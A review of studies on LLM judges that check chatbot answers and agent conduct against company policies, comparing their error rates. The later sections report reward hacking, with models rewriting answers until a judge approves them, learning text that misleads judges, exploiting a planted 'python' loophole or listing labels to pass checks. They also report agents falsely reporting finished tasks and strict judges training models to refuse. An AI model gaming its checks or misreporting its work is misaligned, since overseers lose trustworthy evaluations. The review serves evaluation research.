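In COPAL, language models write the contracts that the judge uses, and its judgments can only be as good as those contracts. When GPT-5.5 is prompted to write a question, it is also told to specify what the answer may and must not contain. GPT-5.5 was also one of the nine chatbots tested, and it had the lowest error rate. Changing the judge hardly affects the ranking, but every judge used the same contracts, so this doesn't rule out an advantage for GPT-5.5 from having helped write them.

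GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 assessed whether 120 of the contracts were reasonable, and they agreed on all 120. No person audited the contracts. The models' agreement is weak evidence that their assessments were right, since one of them had helped to write the contracts and models can make the same mistake. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, edited the parts of a scoring guide on which LLM judges disagreed. This increased agreement among the judges more than editing other parts did, but it did not increase their agreement with human raters.

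The two models also compared each contract with the extracted rules rather than with the original policies. When they checked whether the rules were faithful to the policies, they agreed on only 80.8% of 120 cases. If a rule loses a condition during extraction, the contract can match the rule and still misstate the policy. A formal checker has the same weakness when its formulas leave something out.

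Model-written checklists have done much worse than human ones elsewhere. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had judges choose the better of two answers in 1,147 deliberately difficult pairs. Gemini 3 Flash was right 56.4% of the time without a checklist, 58.0% with one it wrote itself and 85.3% with one written by people. Having models generate more checklists or revise them several times made little difference.

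In one of their examples, a user asks what 120,000 will yield in savings over 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human checklist requires the answer to point out the missing rate. The model's checklist tests the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed a rate of 3% over one that asked for the rate. A contract with the same flaw would lead a judge to approve answers that depend on an unstated condition.

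*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) also found that the benefit of model-written checklists depended on the task and the judge. Using them only where a judge's verdicts were inconsistent often helped it choose between two answers, but not when it scored a single answer.

COPAL's contracts are probably easier to get right than the checklists in *RubricBench*, because the company's policies supply the criteria. The checklist writers had only the user's request and had to infer what mattered. COPAL also starts from a known set of rules and builds the question around them.

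A checklist can also lack a category for the most serious errors. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. Its judge scored only intent, brand voice and personalisation, which left no category for half of the 30 recurring faults that people had found. The judge's notes described a problem with the basket or order confirmation in 114 conversations, and in 113 of them it recorded the problem under brand voice. None of these notes stopped a conversation from passing, because the system's final check ignored the judge's scores. In one batch, that check passed all 100 conversations, although people had found 23 defects in them, so no formula could recover the error rate from its results.

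A company that wants to use contracts on live traffic has to work in the opposite direction from COPAL, starting with the customer's question and then finding the rules that apply to it. Staff could write and review contracts for the most common types of request. For anything else, a model would have to combine the policies into a contract after the question arrives, a task that the judge doesn't have to do in COPAL. The 80.5% agreement was measured with contracts prepared in advance, so agreement may be lower for these requests.

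## Exceptions and conditions: which rules are misapplied

Without a handling contract like COPAL's, a judge must decide whether an exception covers the case and whether a condition makes a rule stricter. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested these steps separately and identified which kinds of rule caused the errors.

In SafePyramid, a model reads a conversation between a user and a chatbot, along with a policy on what the chatbot may say, and lists every rule the chatbot broke. This is a test of moderation, so applying the results to judges that check answers about refunds or benefits is an inference. Both tasks require deciding whether the facts of a case meet a rule's condition. But a SafePyramid policy states what the chatbot has to say, whereas a judge of refund answers must work out which conditions an answer should have mentioned.

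### Three levels of rules

The test has 1,000 conversations in ten areas, such as privacy and fraud, and three policies for each conversation. In one conversation, a startup founder asks how to store voice recordings from people's homes without asking for consent every time. The chatbot helps but repeatedly suggests consulting a lawyer.

At the lowest level, a policy has 16 rules on average, and a model can check each one separately. "Decisive" rules concern something that the chatbot did or should have done. "Distractor" rules, such as a ban on explaining how to collect recordings from public websites, concern the same subject, but nothing in the conversation triggers them.

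The middle level keeps these rules and adds about 13 that change how they apply. An exception waives a rule and puts another requirement in its place. A conditional rule makes an existing rule stricter in certain circumstances. Here is how three of the added rules change the verdicts on the voice recordings:

| Original rule and verdict | Added rule | New verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No anonymisation methods as a way around consent: broken | Exception: because a strict privacy law came up earlier, the chatbot may give methods if it warns that they may not replace consent | It gave the warning, so neither rule is broken |
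| No steps for storing sensitive recordings automatically: broken | Exception: because the user mentioned children, the chatbot may give steps if it describes a way to verify parental consent | It described none, so the exception is broken instead |
| Code examples must come with advice to consult a professional: kept | Conditional: because the user is short of time, the chatbot must also warn of penalties for going live without consent | It gave no such warning, so the original rule is broken |

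At the highest level, the policy has 33 rules on average and uses the terms of an invented legal framework. For the voice recordings, a conversation enters "Contested Standing" when the user claims an exemption that the chatbot hasn't verified. Because the terms are invented, a model can't rely on what it knows about privacy law and has to apply the definitions as written.

Some of the exceptions, such as lifting a ban because children are involved, would appear in few real policies, and a model that follows common sense gets them wrong. Exceptions in a refund policy usually have an obvious purpose, so models may handle them better.

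Language models also wrote the conversations and policies, and three models set the correct answers by majority vote. Experts reviewed a random sample of these answers and agreed with over 90% of them. Zhang and colleagues didn't test trained people on the same task.

### Scores by level

The table shows how often each model listed exactly the right set of broken rules, and its disagreement rate. That rate is the number of rules it wrongly listed or missed, divided by the number that either the model or the answer key lists as broken.

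| Model | Exact: independent rules | Exact: interacting rules | Exact: invented framework | Disagreement at each level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% | 10%, 15%, 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% | 9%, 21%, 37% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.8% | 30.1% | 10.6% | 11%, 19%, 32% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 30.2% | 13.1% | 15%, 20%, 32% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% | 11%, 30%, 53% |
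| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 18%, 52%, 68% |

The exact scores overstate the difficulty of interacting rules, because the policies that contain them are longer and give a model more chances to make a mistake. GPT-5.5's disagreement rates imply about 0.6 errors per conversation with 16 independent rules and about one with 29 interacting rules, so it misjudges slightly under 4% of the rules in both cases. Its exact score falls from 54% to 35% mainly because the policies are longer. Other models do make more errors per rule when the rules interact. By the same calculation, Claude's error rate per rule rises from a little over 3% to about 5%, and Grok's from 4% to between 6% and 9%. With the invented frameworks, even GPT-5.5 misjudges between 6% and 9% of the rules.

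Much of the difficulty with interacting rules is finding the ones that belong together. In a second test, the models judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already picked out. GPT-5.5's exact score on interacting rules rose from 35.3% to 51.5%, and that of GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an open-weight model OpenAI built for applying custom safety policies, rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. The method requires someone to organise the rules beforehand, as with COPAL's contracts, and a separate model call for each rule. It didn't help GPT-5.5 with the invented frameworks, and on independent rules the model's score fell from 54.0% to 47.8%.

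Longer reasoning also helped most where the rules were complicated. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting made little difference on independent rules, but it increased a more forgiving matching score by 5.5 points on interacting rules and 14.5 points on invented frameworks.

### Independent rules: similar words, different meaning

Zhang and colleagues counted the errors by type of rule, then looked for the causes in a sample, of unstated size, of GPT-5.5's errors. Among independent rules, slightly less than half were decisive, but these accounted for most errors, often more than 90%. The models were good at ignoring rules that didn't apply, and mostly misjudged what the chatbot had said.

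In 54% of the sampled errors on decisive rules, GPT-5.5 matched words in the reply to a rule without checking the rule's scope. For example, one rule forbade the chatbot to suggest that AI could qualify as a co-author because of how much text it wrote. When a user asked whether AI deserves co-authorship if it wrote most of a paper, the chatbot replied that "some might argue it deserves credit", but that most guidelines rule this out because AI is a tool. GPT-5.5 quoted the first half of that reply as proof that the chatbot had broken the rule, ignoring that the chatbot had attributed the view to others and then countered it.

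GPT-5.5 made similar errors on distractor rules, except that it overlooked a word in the rule. One rule forbids giving *exact* deadlines for deleting biometric data, such as fingerprints. The chatbot had suggested that the user "delete it after the event, perhaps", and GPT-5.5 counted this as a deadline. Overlooking a qualifier in this way caused 58% of the sampled distractor errors.

An LLM judge could make the same mistake with an answer that corrects a misconception about refunds. For example, an answer might say that some passengers expect a refund when they miss their flight, but that the policy doesn't give one. A judge that considers only the first half would reject this correct answer.

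### Exceptions triggered by a similar phrase

Once rules interact, exceptions become the largest source of errors for most models. The following example comes from the highest level, but the mistake doesn't depend on the invented terms. A user asks how to moderate a video of an exorcism that involves a child. One rule restricts what the chatbot may say about criteria for identifying abuse. An exception lifts this restriction if the user asks *exclusively* about the ethical balance between religious freedom and child welfare, in which case the chatbot must present that question as unresolved.

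The user asks one question about the balance but also asks for detailed moderation steps and for criteria, so the exception doesn't apply according to the answer key. GPT-5.5 applied it based only on the question about balance, and flagged the chatbot for not calling the matter unresolved. In 43% of its sampled errors on exception rules, GPT-5.5 applied an exception whose condition wasn't met.

GPT-5.5's reading has some basis, because "inquiry" could mean a single question rather than the whole conversation. But GPT-5.5 also listed the original rule as broken, even though the exception would have waived that rule for any question it covered. The error may therefore be due partly to loose drafting and partly to careless reading.

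The count by rule type probably understates how many errors exceptions cause. If a model wrongly applies an exception and drops the original rule from its list, the error seems to count against the original rule rather than the exception.

That kind of error is also the more dangerous one for a company. Suppose a passenger who arrived after the gate closed writes that the staff "wouldn't let me board". A judge might wrongly apply the exception for passengers denied boarding and approve an answer that promises a refund the passenger isn't owed.

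### Conditional rules in unfamiliar terms

Conditional rules cause a growing share of the errors at the highest level, especially for weaker models such as Grok 4.3. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a conversation in which a journalist asks about armed guards at solar farms. At the middle level, a conditional rule makes Rule 16 stricter, and GPT-5.5 applied it correctly, listing only Rule 16 as broken. At the highest level, two conditional rules make a different Rule 16 stricter, and GPT-5.5 wrongly listed both as broken along with Rule 16. Errors of this kind rose from 2% per conversation at the middle level to 26% at the highest.

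Listing a conditional rule by mistake often won't matter if the checker only accepts or rejects answers. GPT-5.5 had correctly found that Rule 16 was broken, so the extra rule numbers wouldn't change the verdict. They would matter to a reviewer who uses the list to correct the answer.

The researchers conclude that the invented framework caused the increase, since the conversation and the instructions stayed the same. But the rules changed too. A different language model wrote them, and their validation checklist required new trigger conditions and new logic. Policies at the highest level also average ten conditional rules, compared with seven at the middle level. The larger number of rules can't explain a thirteenfold increase by itself, but the new wording might.

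### Loan applications: documents the checker couldn't open

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) tested an LLM judge on real documents at Erste Bank in Austria. The model, Claude Opus 4.8, first turned the 90 paragraphs of the bank's corporate lending policy into 36 rules, each stored with its conditions and exceptions. It then checked 11 loan applications against the rules, one at a time. In this policy, an "exception" is a departure from the rules that the bank may allow but must document, such as a loan without the usual safeguards. The model therefore had to notice departures rather than decide whether an exception cancelled a rule.

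The bank already knew of 13 such exceptions in the 11 applications, and the model marked 11 of the 13. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 98%. In one of the two misses, the model identified the exception but marked the rule as met because the application already mentioned the exception. In the other, the new loan lacked covenants, which are promises by the borrower, such as keeping its debts below a certain level. The end of the application listed covenants from an earlier loan, and the model couldn't determine which loan they belonged to.

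The model also found exceptions that staff had overlooked, such as missing collateral. It applied at least one conditional rule correctly. Companies above a certain turnover must complete a full questionnaire on environmental and social risks, while smaller ones need only a simpler form. The model identified that the company was below the threshold and reported that the simpler form was missing.

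The model reported compliance in 290 of the 396 checks. The other 106 average nearly ten per application, though several can concern the same problem. Voboril reports that the model tended to flag too much, but an expert reviewed only selected findings, so the false rejection rate is unknown.

In 25 checks, the model answered that information was missing, mainly because a rule or an application referred to a document the model couldn't open. The lending policy alone refers to 38 other documents. Missing information was also hard to distinguish from a broken rule. In one case, the model reported a breach because an application had no industry risk analysis. Voboril counts this as correct because the analysis wasn't in the files the model received. But those files were incomplete, so the bank may have had the analysis elsewhere.

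When a policy says "see the fee table" and an LLM judge has only the policy, a judge limited to yes or no has to guess or reject any answer that relies on the table. A separate verdict for missing documents is more useful because it shows staff which file to add, and one added file may settle many future questions.

### Privacy policies: the wording of the question

*Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (Alashwali and Alhuzali, 2026) compares GPT-5 with human readers on 91 privacy policies from online shops in Saudi Arabia, where the PDPL is the data protection law. Two researchers answered four questions about each policy, first separately and then together until they agreed. GPT-5 answered the same questions once, with "yes", "no" or "other". The last column shows how often the two researchers agreed before they discussed their answers, on a slightly different set of 91 websites.

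| Does the policy state... | GPT-5 agreed with the final human answer | The two people agreed at first |
|---|---|---|
| how long the shop keeps personal data? | 96% | 82% |
| a right to have the data destroyed? | 92% | 82% |
| a right to a copy of the data? | 58% | 77% |
| how to make a complaint? | 81% | 85% |
| All four questions | 82% | 82% |

Overall, GPT-5 agreed with the final answers as often as the two people had agreed with each other. The people's agreement rose with practice, from 64% of the answers in the first fifth of the websites to 86% in the rest, after they discussed what each answer should mean. GPT-5 did not have that discussion to draw on.

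GPT-5 and the people gave different answers in 66 cases, 31 of them because of one phrase. One question asked about a right to a copy "in a readable and clear format", which is the law's wording. The people had decided to answer "yes" even if a policy didn't mention the format, while GPT-5 took the phrase literally and gave a stricter answer. Without those 31 cases, overall agreement would be 90%. They are hard to call errors, since GPT-5 answered the question as written. A company that wants a looser reading has to specify it in the prompt.

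GPT-5 was more lenient than the people in 20 cases. In ten of them, it seems to have relied on the rules of another legal system. Under European law, a right of "access" to personal data includes a right to a copy, but Saudi law treats the two as separate rights. GPT-5 treated "access" as enough to cover both. Judges of contracts make similar unstated assumptions, but here the researchers gave GPT-5 only the shop's policy and told it to use nothing else. The prompt didn't include the Saudi law, which contains the distinction, and as with the loans, the missing document was part of the problem.

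In other lenient answers, GPT-5 applied a statement beyond its scope. Two policies let customers delete their account data, and GPT-5 counted this as a right to have all personal data destroyed. For two other policies with such a limited right, it answered "no". The people chose "other" for all four policies. A prompt that explains how to treat partial rights might make such answers more consistent.

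The researchers attributed only two disagreements to clear errors by GPT-5, which both times mistook general contact details in the page footer for a complaints procedure. Four disagreements were due to human errors. For example, the readers overlooked statements in a 5,930-word policy and in another whose text was hidden in 26 folding menus. They also recorded a general right to have data destroyed when a shop had offered to remove customers' details if they disagreed with *changes to its policy*. GPT-5 correctly included the condition. Correcting the four errors raised overall agreement only to 83%. As in Seo and colleagues' cleaning of benchmark labels, any mistakes made by both the model and the people remain.

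### Recurring errors

Judges in several studies reacted to relevant words without checking their scope. GPT-5.5 made this mistake with the remark about co-authors, and GPT-5 made it with the footers and account data. *CompliBench* (2026), which tests judges on whether dialogues follow a company's guidelines, also lists applying the wrong guideline as a type of error. This pattern is therefore the best supported of those in SafePyramid, and the most likely to recur when judges check answers about policies.

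Judges are also too strict in several studies, but for different reasons. In *CompliBench*'s manual analysis, 25 of the errors on dialogue turns that followed the guidelines occurred because the judge enforced a guideline beyond its intent, for example by demanding exact wording. With the privacy policies, the question itself caused most of the strict answers. SafePyramid's worked examples of false flags all come from GPT-5.5, which also rejected nearly half of the good answers in COPAL's audit, so the tendency may belong to that model more than to judges in general.

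The evidence that models struggle with conditional rules in unfamiliar terms and apply exceptions too readily comes only from SafePyramid. *ContextAdapt* (2026), which tests how models adapt their own answers to professional settings, found the opposite error with exceptions to be more common. Models failed to apply a valid exception in 3.5% of the relevant answers and invoked one without grounds in 1.3%. Answering a question is a different task from checking an answer, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a company can't assume that its judge will err in only one direction. For each exception in its policy, it needs test answers about a customer who qualifies and about one who narrowly doesn't.

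## Judges used to revise answers and train agents

Most of the judges described so far assessed answers that their verdicts had not influenced. But a company can also send a rejected answer back to the chatbot for revision with the judge's reasons, or train a model on the judge's verdicts. Both uses favour answers the judge accepts, including those it accepts by mistake.

Suppose a checker wrongly approves 5% of bad answers, and a chatbot rewrites each rejected answer up to ten times. If every version is bad and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that it approves one of the eleven versions is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. The chance rises to 85% with a false approval rate of 15.6%, the rate for a single call to Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the government-rules test. Feedback may help the chatbot fix the answer, but it also reveals what the checker is likely to approve.

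### Ten attempts to pass

Bayless and colleagues ran such a loop on the 522 answers from that test. Whenever a checker rejected an answer, Claude Sonnet 3.7 rewrote it using the checker's feedback and the government page, up to ten times. The first three columns of figures show the share of answers each checker accepted.

| Checker | Before revision | After one revision | After up to ten | Accepted answers to unanswerable questions (of 14) |
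|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 10.5% | 15.5% | 23.6% | 1 |
| Judge, unanimous panel of three | 23.8% | 68.2% | 77.6% | 9 |
| Judge, one call | 42.0% | 94.6% | 99.8% | 14 |
| Judge, sentence-level FACTS prompt | 38.7% | 93.1% | 100% | 14 |

A rise in acceptance can reflect a real improvement in the answers. The researchers had removed or swapped the conditions in many of them, and a model that can read the page can restore those conditions. But 14 of the questions have no answer on the page, so a perfect checker would accept at most 508 of the 522 answers (97.3%), whereas the single judge accepted 521.

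Those 14 questions are the strongest evidence in the experiment because people had labelled them as unanswerable. For the revised answers as a whole, Bayless and colleagues use other checkers' verdicts as the ground truth, and the result depends heavily on which checker they use. The soundness rate of the single judge's approvals is 10.3% when measured against ARc, 56.3% against the unanimous panel and 80.8% against the sentence-level FACTS prompt. The first figure is too low because ARc rejects most good answers. The other two checkers use the same Sonnet 3.7 that judged and rewrote the answers, so they probably make some of the same mistakes.

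Even the count of 14 false approvals may be too high. The rewriting model may have changed some answers to "the page doesn't say", which a judge would be right to accept. The researchers haven't published the revised texts, so readers can't check. ARc might reject such an answer, because its variables describe the rules and not what the page covers.

ARc's low count also reflects how few answers it approves overall. It accepted 24% of the other revised answers, and a checker that approved 24% of answers at random would accept at most one of the 14 about one time in eight. The panel accepted 78% of the others and 64% of the 14. Neither result is good evidence that the checker can recognise an unanswerable question, though rejecting most answers does limit how many a chatbot can get approved by trying repeatedly.

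*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested judges that had no reference answer. A model can learn to get such judges to approve its answers without becoming more accurate. Making the judge commit to its own answer before ruling cut its false approval rate from 71.9% to 1.2%. A judge of policy answers that first concluded "the page doesn't say" might also be less likely to accept an invented rule, but nobody has tested this on the 14 questions.

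ARc's feedback worked better on policies from six businesses, where three rounds of revision raised the share of answers it accepted from 10.8% to 43.9%. Most of the gain came from answers that had lacked a condition, which the chatbot added with help from the solver's scenarios. Revision helped less when ARc couldn't translate an answer reliably, because the fault was often in the rules. These figures are based only on ARc's own verdicts, so they include any answers it accepted because of a mistake in its rules.

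### Good answers sent back for revision

False rejections matter in a revision loop too, because they send good answers back for rewriting. In the government-rules test, about 64% of the answers that ARc's strictest setting rejected were good, as were 53% of those the single judge rejected. The prompt for the rewriting model describes the feedback as an explanation of "why the original answer is incorrect", which gives the model little scope to leave a good answer unchanged. The revised answers have no human labels, so the number of good answers that got worse is unknown.

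In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured this kind of damage on tasks that a program could score. A model revised its work once after receiving a report from a judge, a report from the scoring program, or only an instruction to revise. The table shows the share of the work that was correct.

| | Following instructions | Answering from a text | School arithmetic |
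|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the instructions, text or problem | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with them | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Report from the scoring program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the first task, which has requirements such as word limits, reports from the judge that couldn't see the instructions led the model to meet 90 requirements it had missed and break 331 it had met. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of those 331, and the model broke the rest while changing something else. The pass rate still fell by 8 points when the judge saw the user's request but not the specific requirements. A company would take a similar risk if it had a judge criticise answers about its policy without showing the judge that policy.

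The benefit of seeing the material depended on the judge. With the Gemini model used in the table, the gains were small or negative. When Kumar and colleagues replaced it with Claude Haiku 4.5, the revised work improved on all three tasks, by 7, 16 and 6 points.

Revision can make answers worse even without wrong complaints, as the arithmetic results show. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) reports the same effect when a model converted pictures of tables into web code. Seven rounds of revision made 42% of the financial tables worse and 24% better. Quality fell just as much in a control run without the judge's comments, so the instruction to improve the table was enough to cause the decline. Revision produced some better versions, but no rule for choosing a version by the judge's score beat keeping the first one on both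 of Kim's test sets.

### A booking agent and a strict judge

The judge in *PROBE* made mostly false rejections. It checked a flight-booking chatbot against 20 company policies. Programs could exactly check 16 of these, including the ban on booking flights to restricted destinations. During training, an LLM judge helped score the other four.

Two of the researchers later labelled 208 instances of these four policies and disagreed on only one. In the other 207, the judge flagged 159 violations and the people found 42. The judge made 121 false rejections and 4 false approvals, which means that it flagged 73% of the conduct that was in order. Its precision varied by policy:

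| Policy | Share of the judge's flags that people confirmed |
|---|---|
| Get explicit confirmation before making, changing or cancelling a booking | 0% |
| Suggest a round trip when a return is plausible | 12% |
| Never reveal internal pricing codes | 18% |
| Mention premium options when available | 65% |
| All four | 24% |

Both annotators are authors of the study, so they may agree with each other more than outsiders would, but this is unlikely to explain the judge's poor result. The judge matched their labels in 39.6% of cases, while a judge that flagged nothing would have matched 80%. Before the human check, the researchers had tested only the judge's consistency, and found that repeated calls agreed on over 90% of the labels.

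The confirmation policy shows what probably went wrong. The agent can break this policy only by making or changing a booking without asking, and it rarely reached the booking stage. In one set of test conversations, it made 461 searches but held or booked a flight only nine times. The judge may have flagged replies for not asking for confirmation when there was nothing to confirm.

*PROBE* used these verdicts to train a second model, which plays a customer and earns a reward when the agent breaks a policy. For this model, a false rejection pays as well as a real violation. The researchers compared three training methods:

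- GRPO scores several attempts together and reinforces each according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average. With this method, the number of flags under the confirmation policy rose from 133 to 302 over the course of training. An exact check confirmed none of them.
- DPO uses only the best and worst attempts in each group, and ignores how far apart their rewards are. The researchers saw no such rise.
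- GFlowNet aims to produce attempts in proportion to their reward. The researchers don't report this diagnostic for it.

The difference between GRPO and DPO may be partly chance, since the researchers didn't repeat the training with different random starting points.

The researchers then rescored the conversations using exact checks for all 20 policies instead of the judge. The number of policies for which the best trained models had found violations fell from 12 (60%) to 11 (55%), with only the confirmation policy dropping out. A larger, untrained model stayed at 7 (35%), and the ranking of the methods didn't change.

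This measure hides much of the judge's effect, because a policy counts once however often the agent breaks it, and 16 of the 20 policies had exact checks from the start. The number of violations is more sensitive to the judge. The model trained with GRPO had 1,176 violations per 100 conversations with the judge, while a GRPO model from one stage of training had 144 with exact checks. The two models aren't identical, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the original count depended on the judge.

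### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In training, the kind of error often matters more than the error rate, according to a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*. Random errors mostly slow learning down. They shrink the average difference in reward between good and bad answers by the factor

J = 1 − false approval rate − false rejection rate

For *PROBE*'s judge, J is 1 − 4/42 − 121/165, or about 0.17. In the government-rules test, J was 0.38 for a single call to Sonnet 3.7 and 0.13 for ARc's strictest setting. If the errors were random, the single call would give a model a stronger training signal than ARc at that setting.

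But a model can learn to trigger a systematic error, and J is then a poor guide to the outcome. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted such errors in an otherwise exact checker of arithmetic answers. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker also accepted answers containing the word "python", the trained model got 0.6% of the problems right, compared with 85.6% when it trained with the unaltered checker. A planted error that worked only half the time did not cause such damage, because the model gained too little from it.

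Training with a stronger judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained with judges that reason before ruling did much better than models trained with judges that don't, when a separate, stronger judge scored them. But the models got their high scores partly by learning to write text that misleads judges, and that text also did well on widely used benchmarks.

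False rejections can teach a model to stop answering. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" half a point. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. After training, Llama 3.1 8B answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former capitals it could name before, none of which had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it still gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

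In a version with a less strict judge, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. Refusals rose from 5% when all 12 were accepted to 90% when all 12 were rejected. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges doubted the same answers. The loss was hard to see in the model's overall accuracy or share of refusals.

These judges graded from memory, without a document, but the same problem might still arise when a company trains a chatbot on its policy. If the judge is too strict about one exception in the policy, the chatbot might learn to refuse every question about that exception. Measuring refusals separately for each part of the policy would reveal this, while an overall refusal rate might not.

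### Why one judge seemed lenient and the other strict

In the main test, a single call to Sonnet 3.7, without revisions, was much more likely to reject a good answer than to accept a bad one. The loop made the judge look lenient because only rejected answers get another attempt. In *PROBE*, training rewards flags instead. Some of the labelled conversations may come from models already trained to attract flags, so training may have made the judge look stricter than it would be with ordinary customers.

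*PROBE*'s precision was poor partly because people found violations in only 20% of the instances. If half had been violations, the same error rates would give a precision of 55% instead of 24%. But the low base rate doesn't explain why the judge flagged 73% of the instances without a violation, since that rate is calculated only from those instances.

When judges check an agent's conduct, some make few false rejections, while others miss real failures. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a judge looked for breaches of procedure by retail and airline agents, and a manual review confirmed 92% to 95% of its findings. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that judges in similar settings missed many cases where an agent falsely reported that it had finished a task. Simple detectors found four to eight times as many of these cases for the same amount of human review.

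The surrounding software can also hide what a judge finds. In Zhang and colleagues' study of a food-ordering chatbot, the judge noted a suspected fault in 125 of 220 conversations. The final check ignored these notes, so the judge would have seemed extremely lenient to anyone who saw only that check.

A judge's reliability can depend heavily on what it sees and what its prompt asks for. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in the work of a simulated refund desk, such as paying a refund without checking eligibility. A 14-billion-parameter model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 33 of 100 faultless runs. The same model flagged none of them when it saw every step and had instructions to check each one. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged all 100, so the choice of model matters too.

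A judge can also flag correct conduct because it doesn't take the agent's rules into account. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a bank's manual required an agent to tell certain customers that their transfer was "under standard processing". The judges, whose instructions were not to assess policy compliance, often labelled this statement misleading.

*PROBE*'s judge received the policy, the relevant part of the conversation and the agent's tool results. But it could answer only "violation" or "no violation", and its prompt didn't ask first whether the policy applied. Three of the four policies require the agent to do something only in certain circumstances, so a judge that skips this question will flag many harmless omissions. The missing question can't explain all the errors, because the judge also did badly on the ban on revealing pricing codes, which always applies. The prompt is a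 plausible cause of much of the strictness, but the researchers neither tested other prompts nor named the judge model. Running several models on the same 207 instances, with and without a first question about whether the policy applies, would help to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model.

### Replacing the judge with exact checks

A program could have checked *PROBE*'s confirmation policy without a judge, by looking for each booking, change or cancellation and checking whether the customer confirmed it first. If the agent's actions are on record, a program can check prices, dates and passenger limits just as easily.

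The other three policies are harder to check because they depend on what the agent wrote. *PROBE*'s exact checks compare the agent's replies with fixed text patterns and the tool results. They always give the same verdict on the same conversation, but they can miss a violation in unexpected wording. The researchers tested the judge against the human labels but don't report how well the new checks agree with those labels.

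In Mohammadi's refund desk, eight exact rules caught every fault of four types and raised no false alarms on the 100 faultless runs. They caught no faults of the other two types, which were looking up the order again instead of the refund policy and adding an invented promise to the reply. A ninth rule, which required the steps in a fixed order, caught all 50 of the lookup faults. But when a real agent did the work, this rule also flagged 27 of the 47 runs that had passed the other eight, so even an exact rule can forbid harmless behaviour.

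The judge that checked every step also had trouble catching the invented promises. Of the four promises Mohammadi used, it caught one every time but caught the other three in only one of 42 cases. This is a serious gap for a company whose chatbot answers questions about refunds, because a false promise may be the most expensive mistake the chatbot can make. A formal checker like ARc could help if it can translate the promise into the terms of the policy.

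Models can learn to exploit exact checks too. Gupta and Joshi describe logic puzzles in which models had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only whether they had labelled the examples correctly. After training, one model listed the labels instead of giving a rule on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. Similarly, if a confirmation check looked only for the word "yes", a refund agent could learn to get a "yes" to some other question.
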